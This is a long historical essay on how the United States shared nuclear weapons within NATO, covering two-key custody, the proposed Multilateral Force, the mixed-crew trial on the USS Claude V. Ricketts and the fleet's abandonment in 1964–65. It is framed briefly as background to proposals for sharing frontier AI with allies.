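# The end of NATO's Multilateral Force, the nuclear-sharing terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the case for sharing frontier AI with allies

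## How American nuclear weapons were shared within NATO before the treaty

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a state with nuclear weapons lets allies without them help store them, carry them or plan their use. The United States built the best-known such arrangement in the 1950s with its partners in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance formed in 1949 against the Soviet Union. It stationed warheads in Europe for allied aircraft and missiles to deliver, but American soldiers kept custody of the warheads unless the president ordered their release. In 1960 the United States proposed going further with a jointly owned nuclear fleet called the Multilateral Force, which was never created. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which bars the spread of nuclear weapons to further states, left the older arrangement in place.

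The episode is newly relevant because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some proposals would have the United States share these models with its allies so that the allies do not need to build their own. American officials made much the same argument about nuclear warheads in the early 1960s, mainly with West Germany in mind.

### Sputnik and the West German question

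NATO relied on nuclear weapons from the start because its members did not expect to stop the Soviet army without them. The first American atomic weapons reached Europe in September 1954 (Alberque, 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). The United States backed them with a promise to answer an attack on Western Europe with its whole arsenal, which Europeans found easy to believe while the Soviet Union had few means of hitting American cities.

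In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to another continent. Selezneva writes in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* that many Europeans began to doubt that the United States would fight for them once its own territory was vulnerable to a Soviet strike, and that several governments considered their own nuclear programs. Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe increased the doubt.

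West Germany caused the most concern. It lay on the front line, its economy was growing fast, and its armed forces were the second largest in NATO. Its defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, supposedly called nuclear weapons "the symbol, the characteristic feature and decisive criterion of sovereignty". Selezneva takes the quotation from a 1964 statement by the Soviet news agency TASS, which was not a neutral source, but Alberque also finds that remarks by West German politicians unnerved governments on both sides of the Cold War. Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War, which had ended barely fifteen years earlier. They also kept their own allies well away from Soviet warheads and wanted NATO to do the same.

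In October 1954, under the Paris Agreements that brought West Germany into NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. This did not stop West Germany from accepting a finished weapon from an ally, paying for a share of production abroad, or training its forces to deliver American warheads. Adenauer had also made the promise to his Western partners, so Moscow had no treaty to hold him to. The limits of the promise mattered after Sputnik, when France and West Germany discussed nuclear sharing between themselves. Alberque counts those talks among the pressures that pushed Washington into making an offer.

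### The stockpile decision and the two keys

The offer came in Paris, where NATO's heads of government met from 16 to 19 December 1957. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* calls this the alliance's first top-level meeting since its creation. According to NATO's communiqué, *International Situation*, the leaders decided to establish stocks of nuclear warheads that would be "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need". They also agreed to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's military chief on the continent, who has always been an American.

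The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the division of labour that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had worked out the month before. The United States would supply the warheads and the people to keep and service them. The allies would provide the additional storage sites, guard them against outside attack and help to house the Americans. Under the resulting two-key arrangement, an ally operates the aircraft or missile, while the United States keeps the warhead until the president releases it. Some of the missiles had two physical keys, but the term is figurative for aircraft and artillery.

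This arrangement resulted from American law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbade any foreign government to possess an American atomic weapon. Congress loosened the act in 1958 to allow transfers of design information, nuclear material and non-nuclear parts, but not complete weapons. The executive branch therefore needed a way to describe a warhead that was on an allied base but not in allied possession. It chose the term "custody", which does not appear in the act. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used the term in presenting the offer to the allies. NATO's military headquarters then defined it to mean that unauthorized access to a weapon, or to information about it, would require "an act of force", though nobody specified how much force.

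The host country had to consent before any nuclear sharing began. A government that wanted American warheads for its own forces signed a stockpile agreement on storage, custody and release, an agreement for cooperation that allowed the sharing of secret weapons data, and technical arrangements between the two countries' armed services. The president then had to approve the dispersal of the warheads. Officials did not always follow this sequence, and a 1960 congressional inquiry found that some countries had stockpile agreements but no agreement for cooperation.

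West Germany and Italy agreed to store American nuclear weapons almost without discussion and did not ask when or how the United States might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. France refused to admit the nuclear weapons for American fighter-bombers on its soil unless it controlled them. The United States did not give France control and instead moved 225 of the aircraft to Britain and West Germany in 1959, Time reported.

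How much control the Americans kept over a warhead depended on the weapon that carried it. The Honest John, an artillery rocket with a range of some 20 miles, did not have to be ready at short notice, so its warhead stayed in storage. If commanders fitted the warhead to the rocket in a crisis, the American custodian would still hold back a part it needed to explode. Time's *West Germany* reported that the West German army had four battalions of these rockets on such terms. The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey did have to be ready at short notice. Holding back a vital part would have delayed a launch too long, so the warheads sat on the missiles at all times. The launch panel took two keys, one from the American custodian and the other from an officer of the allied missile unit. The Department of Defense's historians wrote that American custody "hung by the thin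 thread" of one key.

The release of American warheads to allied forces went through General Lauris Norstad, who was both NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) and commander of the American forces in Europe. If the president authorised the use of nuclear weapons, Norstad in his American capacity would have the custodial units hand over the warheads. The weapons would pass to NATO command only at that point, and allied squadrons and batteries would fire them under his NATO plans.

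The allies could not dictate when the president would release the weapons. The US State Department's *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, a paper of February 1961, quotes the clauses that applied to West Germany. One made the United States responsible for custody. The other required forces to use the weapons under SACEUR's procedures "when the weapons are released by appropriate authority". Neither obliged the president to release them at any particular time. An ally that doubted whether the president would act in a crisis gained nearby warheads and trained crews, but the decision to release the weapons remained his.

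The stockpile still grew quickly. Alberque puts it in the thousands by 1960. About 500 weapons were assigned to NATO countries in early 1961, according to a footnote in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a repost of a National Security Archive text. By the mid-1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the total for NATO's forces at about 7,000 and said it had doubled in five years, which implies about 3,500 around 1961. (The 7,000 figure appears, with a zero missing, in the title of the National Security Archive's *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015).) The exact peak is harder to establish because censors blacked out the yearly totals in the Pentagon's history, and the Archive was still petitioning for them in 2014. Outside estimates for the years around 1970 are only slightly above McNamara's figure.

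### An American bomb for a West German aircraft

Officials at the time often conflated ownership, custody, control and veto. Ownership is legal title to the warhead. Custody is physically holding and guarding it. Control is the power to fire a weapon, or to have it fired, without another state's consent. Veto is a nuclear state's power to stop the use of a weapon it shares.

In April 1962 a State Department observer toured allied bases with inspectors from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads, and described the visit in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a West German air base, the local unit flew F-84 fighter-bombers. Its American bombs were an older type with a removable nuclear capsule. The American detachment on the base consisted of eight officers and forty-eight enlisted men.

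| | In storage | On fifteen-minute alert | After the president's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | United States | United States | United States |
| Custody | United States | United States, through one custodian at each aircraft | West German unit |
| Control | United States | United States | NATO command under SACEUR; a German pilot arms the bomb |
| Veto | United States keeps the bomb locked up | United States withholds the release order | Used up: the bomb needs no further American action |

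Bombs in storage were kept as the written rules required, and taking one without permission would have meant breaking in. They lay in concrete bunkers with two locks, inside a fenced American area where an American custodian controlled the gate. German soldiers patrolled outside the fence, and a German team of seven stood by to answer alarms but could enter only with an American escort.

Weapons on alert were handled differently. About once a week, a convoy with German guards took bombs to the alert area so that the aircraft on standby could be rotated. German soldiers surrounded the pad and looked away while crews attached the weapon, because they were not supposed to learn how it worked. The alert area belonged to the German air force, and German guards controlled entry. The American inspectors were let in only because permission had arrived from German headquarters the day before.

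One American with a pistol stood next to each loaded aircraft. He could use the pistol only to defend his own life or if the Germans asked him to. A German with a machine pistol stood almost beside him. A safety rule required that nobody be alone with a bomb. It was meant to have two Americans watch each other, but on the alert pad a German watched the American instead. The bomb was ready except for the final arming step, which the pilot would carry out in the air.

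The observer concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves to the mated weapons" whenever they thought it necessary, and that the United States had no effective overall plan to prevent it. The report called American custody "essentially symbolic" at the Jupiter sites, where Americans could not reach the warheads without the host's crews and equipment. About two years earlier, Washington had assured the Soviet Union in a diplomatic note that it had "exclusive" custody of these weapons, a claim the observer found hard to defend.

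This was one visitor's judgement, and the same visitor thought the program's personnel capable and dedicated. The Defense Department argued, with some reason, that the Germans would have to use force and break an international agreement to take a bomb, and that this was what custody meant. A West German government that did so in peacetime would also have lost the alliance it depended on. That risk would have deterred it somewhat, though less so in the middle of a war that was going badly.

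Leading members of Congress did not accept the department's reading. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1960, thought that an American bomb loaded on an allied aircraft was already in joint custody and that the law would have to change to permit it. Representative Chet Holifield, also on the committee, was more willing to accept the arrangement while the aircraft was on the ground, but was certain that American custody ended once "the wheels are up". A subcommittee under Holifield toured the European sites late that year and recommended a technical remedy called the permissive action link, a switch that blocks a weapon until someone enters the right code.

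On 10 April 1962, the day before the observer's site visits began, President Kennedy ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the locks as early as practicable for weapons that supported allied forces. The locks changed the American veto more than any clause in the agreements did. Without them, the veto on an alert pad depended on a pistol and German good faith, whereas the locks required a code that the German unit did not have. They were part of the normal safeguards by July 1966, according to a memorandum by Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which is among the papers that Johnson (1966) sent to the secretary of state in *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Fisher confirmed that, even with the locks in place, allied troops still transported American weapons and attached them to their own aircraft and missiles.

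Fisher also explained how a transfer that the law forbade could become lawful in war. In the government's view, no transfer took place while the weapons remained in American custody. The West German pilot could receive the bomb only once war had begun or was about to begin and the president had decided to use the weapons. The president's authority as commander in chief would then override the statute.

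West Germany could prevent its aircraft from delivering an American bomb by refusing to fly them. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, called a non-nuclear country's ability to prevent firing from its territory "negative control", and he saw no reason for a non-proliferation treaty to limit it. Negative control differs from full control because a government that can only refuse cannot ensure that the weapon is used when it wants. After Sputnik, the allies were unsure that it would be.

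### The forecasts of 1963 and the treaty

By the early 1960s the concern extended well beyond West Germany. France tested a bomb in 1960, and the US government had signs that several other countries, some of them allies, were close to doing the same. In February 1963 McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries would join the four nuclear states within ten years, including China by the end of 1963. A month later Kennedy said publicly that without international controls, a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed nations.

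These figures are better evidence of what the administration feared than of what would have happened, which they predict poorly. McNamara's came from a memorandum that compared the spread of weapons with and without a nuclear test ban, at a time when the administration wanted such a ban. Alberque notes that the memorandum's country table also missed developments in Sweden and Switzerland. But people who believed even half of the forecast had reason to act quickly, and the Kennedy administration tried two approaches at once. It backed the proposed fleet to give the allies enough of a role in NATO's nuclear weapons that they would not want their own, and it sought a treaty that would bind everyone.

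The talks on that treaty took place in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired in Geneva. The core of the treaty is in two short articles. Article I forbids the nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. It also forbids them to help or encourage a state without such weapons to make or otherwise acquire them. Article II forbids all other states to accept the weapons or control over them, to make or otherwise acquire them, or to seek or accept help in making them. Neither article mentions storage sites, training, or allied aircraft carrying American bombs.

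## The Multilateral Force: design, purpose and trial at sea

Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor, proposed a jointly owned nuclear fleet after Secretary of State Christian Herter asked him early in 1960 to help plan NATO's next ten years. President Eisenhower liked the idea at once, according to Bowie's own account in a document at the National Security Archive. A fleet also avoided the question of where to put missiles on land. In *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF* (1963), Alessandrini, who was Italy's representative at NATO and took part in the talks on the fleet, recalled that General Norstad had wanted 600 medium-range missiles spread across Europe and that allied governments, above all the French, had resisted.

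### From five submarines to twenty-five ships

Herter put the offer to NATO's ministers in Paris on 16 December 1960. The United States would commit five submarines with Polaris missiles to NATO before the end of 1963, under the release procedures it already used for other weapons. It expected the allies to buy about 100 more missiles for a force with "multilateral ownership, financing and control", preferably at sea. The warheads would stay in American custody. Herter did not propose a rule for deciding when to fire. He said only that the allies would have to develop "a suitable formula", according to the State Department's *Airgram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* (1960). The number of missiles on the five submarines is censored in the airgram, but the journal article *North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1961) gives it as 80, or sixteen per boat.

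Eisenhower's advisers had argued over the plan a month earlier, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council* records. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said the five submarines and their missiles would cost about $750 million. He stressed that the United States would keep full control of the submarines until the allies agreed to build their own part of the force, and doubted that Congress would ever accept NATO control. John Irwin, a Defense Department official, estimated that further submarines would cost about $100 million each, while coastal steamers might carry all 100 allied missiles for $300 million to $400 million.

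Most of the allied ministers were particularly pleased with the five submarines, which would cost them nothing. All of them said the joint force would be complicated, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting*. The Kennedy administration then waited two years for the Europeans to propose a plan.

The wait ended with a dispute over Skybolt, an American missile that the British were counting on for their bombers and that McNamara meant to cancel. On 10 December 1962 he suggested offering them a newer weapon such as Polaris, on condition that the venture become multilateral if a multilateral force was created, according to a record at the National Security Archive. Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed on similar terms at Nassau, in the Bahamas, later that month. Britain would receive Polaris missiles, assign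 them to NATO and support the creation of a multilateral force, but it could withdraw its submarines in a national emergency. Kennedy made France a similar offer, which President Charles de Gaulle rejected on 14 January 1963.

The Nassau agreement left West Germany as the large ally without a comparable offer. Under Secretary of State George Ball went to Bonn that month to explain it to Adenauer. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records Ball as saying that Washington would have preferred to put the British missiles only in a multilateral force but had made allowance for Britain's political problems. He promised West Germany "full and equal participation" in the new force. Adenauer agreed to cooperate, though he observed that Macmillan must have acted suddenly, because the plan seemed to have many gaps.

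Ball still leaned towards submarines, which were harder to find and destroy. By late February Livingston Merchant, the ambassador Kennedy had chosen to negotiate the force, was recommending surface ships. They would be ready sooner and easier to run, and European yards could build them. Alessandrini adds that Congress was likely to object to foreigners aboard nuclear submarines. A critic quoted in Papers Past's *Surface Ships Now Favoured* pointed out that the accepted view at Nassau, two months earlier, had been that surface ships were too slow and too easy to locate, and that Soviet missiles had presumably not become less effective since. Kennedy was less worried about the ships being located. Hijackers had just seized a Venezuelan freighter, the *Anzoátegui*, and the trouble navies had in following it suggested to him that missile ships would also be hard to track.

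Merchant gave Kennedy working estimates that put the two options at about the same total cost, with eight submarines at $1.8 billion and 25 surface ships at "a little more", but warned that he had no precise figures. Time's *Multibafflement* reported $500 million a year for the ships and called this far less than a submarine fleet would cost. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if one compares the cost per missile. On Merchant's estimates, this was about $14 million for the submarines, which would have carried sixteen missiles each, or 128 in all, and a little over $9 million for the ships, which would have carried 200.

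### The draft charter

In late 1963 several NATO governments began meeting weekly in Paris to study the fleet, without committing to join it. Belgium, Britain, Greece, Italy, Turkey, the United States and West Germany took part, and the Netherlands joined the talks later. They started from an American outline called "Basic Elements", which Alessandrini sent to his foreign minister in December. The Americans described it as a basis for discussion, and the group accepted its numbers provisionally.

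The outline provided for 25 merchant-type surface ships carrying 200 Polaris A-3 missiles, eight per ship. No country could supply more than 40 percent of any crew, so each ship would need at least three nationalities. A country's share of the sailors would normally match its share of the funding. A board with one representative per government would run the force and choose its director general and commander. The group agreed that the force would be assigned to SACEUR on terms the board would set.

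The outline capped each country's share of the cost at 40 percent but did not set individual shares. Britain was willing to pay 10 percent, according to *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004), while the Belgian government did not want to raise its defence budget. Greece and Turkey wanted their services to count as payment. These offers suggest that the United States and West Germany would both have paid at or near the ceiling unless Italy and the Netherlands contributed a large share.

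### Who would own the warheads and who could fire them

The two-key arrangement left the warheads in American custody, but under the plan for the joint fleet, the United States would transfer the missiles and warheads to the force itself, which all the partners would own together. The force would have operational control of the weapons, under rules to protect their design secrets and prevent sabotage or unauthorized firing. If the partners dissolved the force, each could take back whatever it had sold or supplied, so the warheads would return to the United States. A partner that left in the first fifteen years could claim nothing.

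| | Five American submarines, 1960 offer | British Polaris submarines after Nassau | Joint fleet, 1963 outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of warheads | United States | Britain | All partners jointly |
| Custody | United States | Britain | The force, under agreed rules |
| Control | United States | Britain, if it withdraws the submarines in an emergency | No single state |
| Veto | United States | Britain | Every partner, under unanimity |

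Kennedy learned only in February 1963 that the fleet would require changing the American law on custody. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, admitted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* that he had not understood this clearly either. Kennedy first looked for an arrangement that left the law alone. The officials working on the plan told him that this would ruin its appeal, because American custodians guarding the warheads on every ship would mark the allies as junior partners. The officials wanted the United States to exercise its control "at the summit", where the other governments would exercise theirs. Kennedy appeared to accept this, on the argument that Congress might agree to change the law as long as the firing decision had to be unanimous.

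Unanimity meant that every partner had a veto. This kept allies from drawing the United States into a nuclear war, and it let American officials tell Congress and the Soviet Union that no West German government could fire a missile on its own. But the veto also limited what the allies would get for their money. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, from another meeting that February, shows Kennedy repeatedly raising this problem. He doubted that the force could have "any real attraction" while the United States kept its veto, and he saw no justification for giving it up. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, had warned him that the concept would collapse unless Washington gave way on control.

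Merchant tried to counter the objection by saying that unanimity would bind the United States too, since its partners could also block the use of the joint missiles. This was true of the 200 missiles on the ships, but the president could still use the rest of the American arsenal without asking anyone.

The outline offered a vote by a group of partners as an alternative to unanimity, and it provided for a review of the initial formula in the light of experience. The group would have to include the United States, so this alternative would have removed the veto from some of the smaller partners but kept the American one. If the partners had later moved to simple majority voting, the Europeans could have outvoted the United States and fired missiles over its objection, with West Germany in the majority. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, named this change as the danger.

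The worry had some basis. Kennedy had edited Merchant's instructions in February to avoid suggesting more flexibility later, yet the outline sent to the allies that year contained the review clause. Bundy had also told Kennedy that in ten years the Europeans would hardly be willing to leave everything in American hands. But any such change would have needed an American president's consent, and Kennedy said that giving up the veto would mean admitting that European interests differed from American ones.

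Speed was another difficulty. Adenauer asked Ball who would order the missiles fired if leaders could not be reached in time. Ball suggested a small executive committee that could act without delay under guidance agreed beforehand. Neither man explained how a committee could act immediately if every government kept a veto.

### What the fleet was supposed to achieve

Few of the fleet's backers claimed that NATO needed the missiles. Kustnetsov notes that the United States would still have held 95 percent of the alliance's nuclear weapons. He writes that support was strongest in the State Department, around Ball, and that the Pentagon was sceptical. Alessandrini, who favoured the plan, wrote that it had begun for military reasons and become mainly political.

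Secretary of State Dean Rusk made the political case to Kennedy in February 1963. He expected more national nuclear forces and closer collaboration between France and West Germany if the United States did nothing, and he asked whether the Americans wanted to "toss Europe into de Gaulle's lap". Merchant thought the West Germans would pay a lot of money for "first-class citizenship" in the alliance. Walt Rostow, the department's head of policy planning, argued that control of the weapons was not important to the West Germans at that point. He said they distrusted the British, the French and the Italians, and wanted above all to keep the United States tied to them. Kennedy asked why they needed anything new if they trusted the Americans so much. Rostow answered that taking part in a nuclear force symbolized equal standing.

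It mattered whether Rostow was right, because the fleet was poorly designed to meet the European doubts that had followed Sputnik. It would have added 200 missiles to the weapons that West Germany could veto, but given it no power to have them fired. Every other partner could have vetoed their use too. According to Kustnetsov, this worried the West Germans, who disliked the idea that other Europeans could veto the use of weapons on German territory.

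Adenauer nevertheless accepted the plan at the end of April 1963, including the surface ships and the requirement of American consent, which supports Rostow's reading. An American assessment of February 1965 (National Security Archive, 1965) supports it only in part. According to the assessment, Bonn was likely to seek an important role in nuclear decisions as well as greater status and an irrevocable American commitment to Europe's defence. Bonn might have been content with unanimity for a long time if it wanted only status, but a wish to take part in decisions would have given it reason to press for the review.

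The hope that the fleet would prevent a West German bomb depended on the same judgement. The American outline did not require partners to renounce nuclear weapons of their own. Adenauer told Ball he assumed that the fleet did not conflict with his 1954 promise. It was meant to make that promise easier to keep by removing a grievance. The British government thought the fleet was more likely to stimulate West German interest in nuclear weapons than to satisfy it. Neither side could prove its case in advance, because both cases depended on what future West German governments would want.

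Jean Monnet, who led a campaign for a united Europe, promoted the fleet as a step towards European unity and a partnership with the United States. Alessandrini hoped that a united Europe would one day replace the separate European members, and his delegation reserved the right to propose changes to the firing rules if that happened. But Kennedy had refused to give up the American veto, and a European force that could not fire without American consent would hardly have been Europe's own. Backers in Washington could describe the fleet as the start of a European force only by leaving the veto question to a later administration.

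The aim of countering de Gaulle conflicted with the force's other aims. Alessandrini believed the main American motive was to get around French obstruction, though he also detected some hope that France would eventually join. According to the 1965 assessment, the West Germans wanted an arrangement that France could at least tolerate. France was unlikely to tolerate a fleet that Merchant recommended as a way to free the West Germans from "the exclusive French embrace".

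The fleet could therefore give Bonn a voice and keep an American safeguard, provided that Bonn valued its standing more than control. But for the deterrent to be truly European, the United States would have to give up its veto, and a fleet meant to counter de Gaulle would strain the Franco-German relations on which European unity depended. Kennedy suspected these problems and kept asking for a fallback that would use national British and American forces under NATO, with an executive committee to consult the allies. Because the Europeans would pay less for this arrangement, they would have a weaker claim to a share of American control.

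### The trial on the USS *Claude V. Ricketts*

In July 1963 Kennedy asked McNamara to study whether a ship in the American Sixth Fleet could sail with a mixed crew. Bundy (1963) wrote in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* that the purpose was to test whether such crews were effective and to show that the United States was still interested in the Multilateral Force. Ball supported the experiment but thought it would look better if the West Germans or the Italians proposed it.

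The White House approved the trial on 20 January 1964. By then Britain, Greece, Italy, Turkey and West Germany had agreed to take part, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*. Belgium declined, and the Netherlands joined later. The navy used a guided-missile destroyer, the USS *Biddle*, and soon renamed it after Admiral Claude Ricketts, who had recently died. Ricketts had toured Europe to answer the allies' military questions about the fleet.

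The trial ran for about eighteen months, from June 1964 until December 1965. A caption on Wikimedia Commons' *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965* breaks down the crew:

| Country | Officers | Enlisted men |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 164 |
| West Germany | 2 | 40 |
| Italy | 2 | 30 |
| Greece | 2 | 24 |
| Britain | 2 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 17 |
| Turkey | 1 | 10 |

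English was the common language, and the sailors slept in quarters assigned by job, regardless of nationality. An Italian officer might be in charge of the bridge, with a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. The allied sailors received extra pay. When one of them broke the rules, the American captain and the senior officer from the sailor's country dealt with it together. These details come from a 2006 magazine article, The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*. The ship spent five months of 1965 in the Mediterranean. Papers Past's *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* reported that its captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, came back "even more convinced" that mixed crews were militarily feasible. Navy Secretary Paul Nitze said the trial had met its objective.

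Fortson and Nitze both had a stake in the trial's success, but later research broadly supports their judgment. Andrew Priest's *In Common Cause* (2005) calls the demonstration a considerable success but finds inherent disadvantages in running a ship with a multinational crew over the long term.

The crew did not meet the standard proposed for the fleet, however. The Americans had planned to reduce their share gradually to 40 percent, and the magazine article describes a limit of 40 percent per country in each department of the ship. By the caption's figures, Americans made up about 53 percent of the crew, so at least one department must have been over the limit. The captain and his second-in-command were also American. The trial showed that allied sailors could work under American officers on an American ship, but running a ship that belongs to eight governments is much harder.

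The *Ricketts* carried no Polaris missiles, so the trial did not test the hardest parts of the plan. Nobody had to guard an American warhead on behalf of eight owners, obtain a unanimous decision to fire, or work out what to do if one government ordered its sailors to refuse. Britain's defence secretary, Denis Healey, told McNamara in late 1964 that the real aim was a system of control that would satisfy the non-nuclear allies and make them familiar with strategic forces, according to a record at the National Security Archive. Serving on a destroyer could help with some of that familiarity, but the system of control was still only a plan when the trial ended, a year after President Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to create the fleet.

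## Why the Multilateral Force was abandoned, 1964 to 1966

Accounts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty often describe a trade in which the United States gave up the joint fleet in 1966 and the Soviet Union, in return, tolerated NATO's older arrangements. Selezneva describes the compromise in roughly these terms. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) took a similar view in a paper of March 1967, now at the National Security Archive. The agency wrote that talks with the Soviets in Geneva in August 1966 had begun to loosen both sides' positions, and that for Washington this "meant giving up on the hardware". Officials used "hardware" for a share in the weapons and "software" for a voice in planning. ACDA's administrative history, held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), dates the treaty's "breakthrough" to September 1966.

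The United States did give up the Multilateral Force in exchange for the treaty, but by then very little of the plan was left. President Johnson had told his officials in December 1964, twenty months before the Geneva talks, to stop pressing the allies to join. In 1966 the American drafts of the treaty still left room for a joint force if the allies ever agreed on one.

### Johnson's order of December 1964

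Johnson gave the fleet qualified support at first. Alberque writes that in April 1964 Johnson told the State Department to reach agreement with the Europeans by the end of the year without "trying to shove the project down the throats" of the participants. In June, Johnson and Ludwig Erhard, who had succeeded Adenauer as West German chancellor, adopted the same target in their *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Chancellor Erhard of Germany* (American Presidency Project, 1964).

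Washington had dropped the target by 8 November. That day Bundy told Johnson not to expect a final agreement even in January, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. Bundy still thought the fleet "the least unsatisfactory means" of tying West Germany to the alliance, and said that Rusk, McNamara and Ball broadly agreed. But he complained that lower-ranking officials with "a passionate commitment" to the project had been running the policy for two years, and that they "drive the French and the British up the wall".

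Bundy wrote a second memorandum under the same title a month later, just before the new British prime minister, Harold Wilson, arrived in Washington. Bundy favoured pushing Wilson hard, but he felt that Johnson had not heard a fair statement of the case against. He recalled that Kennedy had decided in late 1963 that the fleet was not worth having if only intense American pressure could produce it. Going "full steam ahead", Bundy wrote, would mean a long political fight, a confrontation with de Gaulle and perhaps a defeat that would damage the president's prestige. If Johnson pushed less hard, there would probably be no fleet, but "it will not be your fault alone", and there would be time for a "gradual and ceremonial burial".

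Johnson chose to ease American pressure for the force without dropping it. He told Wilson that he had "no intention of forcing the matter now", according to Bundy's record in the State Department's collection. On 17 December he put this in a written order to Rusk and McNamara, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964). No American official was to press for a binding agreement in any forum without his specific instructions. He saw no American need for agreement, even in principle, within the next three months. He also ruled out any agreement until his negotiators had carefully explored French opinion. Bundy had just described de Gaulle's hostility as "fixed", so this condition alone could have delayed the fleet for years.

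The order did not cancel the project. Johnson still listed the advantages of an agreement, including a lower risk of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans", and he told officials not to delay if other governments wanted to move quickly. But the American government had worked harder for the fleet than any other. McNamara had told the West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, that the Americans would not do the selling. When he repeated this to the British in December, Healey asked whether the previous months had been anything less than a selling effort.

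The order soon reached the newspapers. Alberque writes that Johnson leaked it himself so that both the Soviets and the fleet's enthusiasts in the State Department would understand his position. As evidence he cites an article in the *International Herald Tribune* of 13 December 1964, but the memorandum is dated 17 December. The Johnson Library's catalogue confirms that date for Johnson's *Guidelines for Discussions on the Nuclear Defense of the Atlantic Alliance* (1964). A Reuters dispatch from Washington dated 22 December, which the New Zealand Press printed as *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy* (1964), refers to "yesterday's disclosure" of the memorandum, so the leak came on about 21 December. If the earlier article exists as cited, its writer must have had another source, perhaps someone familiar with Wilson's talks.

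Alberque's sequence has a second problem, which matters more for explaining the decision. Johnson issued his guidance more than six weeks before the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message of protest on 1 February 1965, but Alberque presents the guidance as following that message and a series of earlier Soviet protests.

### Britain's rival fleet

Wilson's Labour Party had won power in October 1964. It did not want to buy a new weapons system only two years after Nassau, and it had promised to look again at Britain's independent deterrent. Its answer was the Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF), which had five parts:

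- most of Britain's V-bombers, its long-range nuclear aircraft
- the British Polaris submarines
- at least as many American Polaris submarines
- a jointly owned element with mixed crews, for the non-nuclear allies
- any forces that France chose to add

The State Department's record of the talks in Washington on 7 December shows that British and American ministers were far apart on the plan. Healey offered four submarines and five or six bomber squadrons, which he put at a third of the force's power. Foreign Secretary Patrick Gordon Walker said that equality with the Germans depended on who controlled the weapons and had little to do with who served on the ships. He argued that Britain would already be treating West Germany as an equal if it contributed its submarines and bombers and shared control of them. Ball answered that the West German government had staked its prestige on mixed crews,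 and that if the British stayed out of them, they would be avoiding the one thing in which everyone else took part.

The ministers also disagreed about the American veto. The British wanted Washington to state clearly that it would keep the veto, because they thought some Germans saw the mixed fleet as a step towards a European force without one. McNamara said he had told von Hassel "quite categorically" that the United States would not give it up. But Ball refused to rule out a change forever, because he thought doing so would help de Gaulle's supporters and he wanted to keep the option open for a politically united Europe. Healey warned that this exception could end non-proliferation.

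Two days later Johnson told Wilson that he wanted to establish the areas of agreement "without commitment", according to another State Department record. Alberque writes that Johnson had concluded that the British plan could not work, because any terms that suited Bonn would be unacceptable to London, and vice versa. Under the negotiating rules in his order of 17 December, any agreement with Britain had to take account of West Germany's legitimate interests, and any agreement with West Germany had to take account of those of the other Europeans. This was fair, but it allowed either government to hold up a settlement indefinitely.

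The British put the ANF plan to Johnson at the Washington talks, before his public retreat, so it is better understood as one of the causes of that retreat. Alberque treats it as a response to the retreat and dates its presentation to NATO to January 1965. Strauss, the former West German defence minister, later joked that the ANF, a fleet that was never created, had "torpedoed another fleet that had not sailed".

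### French hostility and Erhard's bilateral idea

By the autumn of 1964 the French government was calling the Multilateral Force hostile to France and incompatible with a proper European policy. Bundy told Johnson that de Gaulle objected because the fleet would draw West Germany, Britain and probably Italy and the Netherlands into a nuclear defence led from Washington. Bundy called the number of Germans who would choose France over the United States "ridiculously small". But he feared that the French would campaign until every parliament had ratified the agreement, and that many people who disliked de Gaulle would still blame Washington for splitting the alliance.

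The French campaign also limited what the Americans could attempt after December. An American policy memorandum from early 1965, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described the possibilities in Europe as "narrowly limited by de Gaulle and the September election" in West Germany. The memorandum proposed only "some quiet forward movement" on the two fleets.

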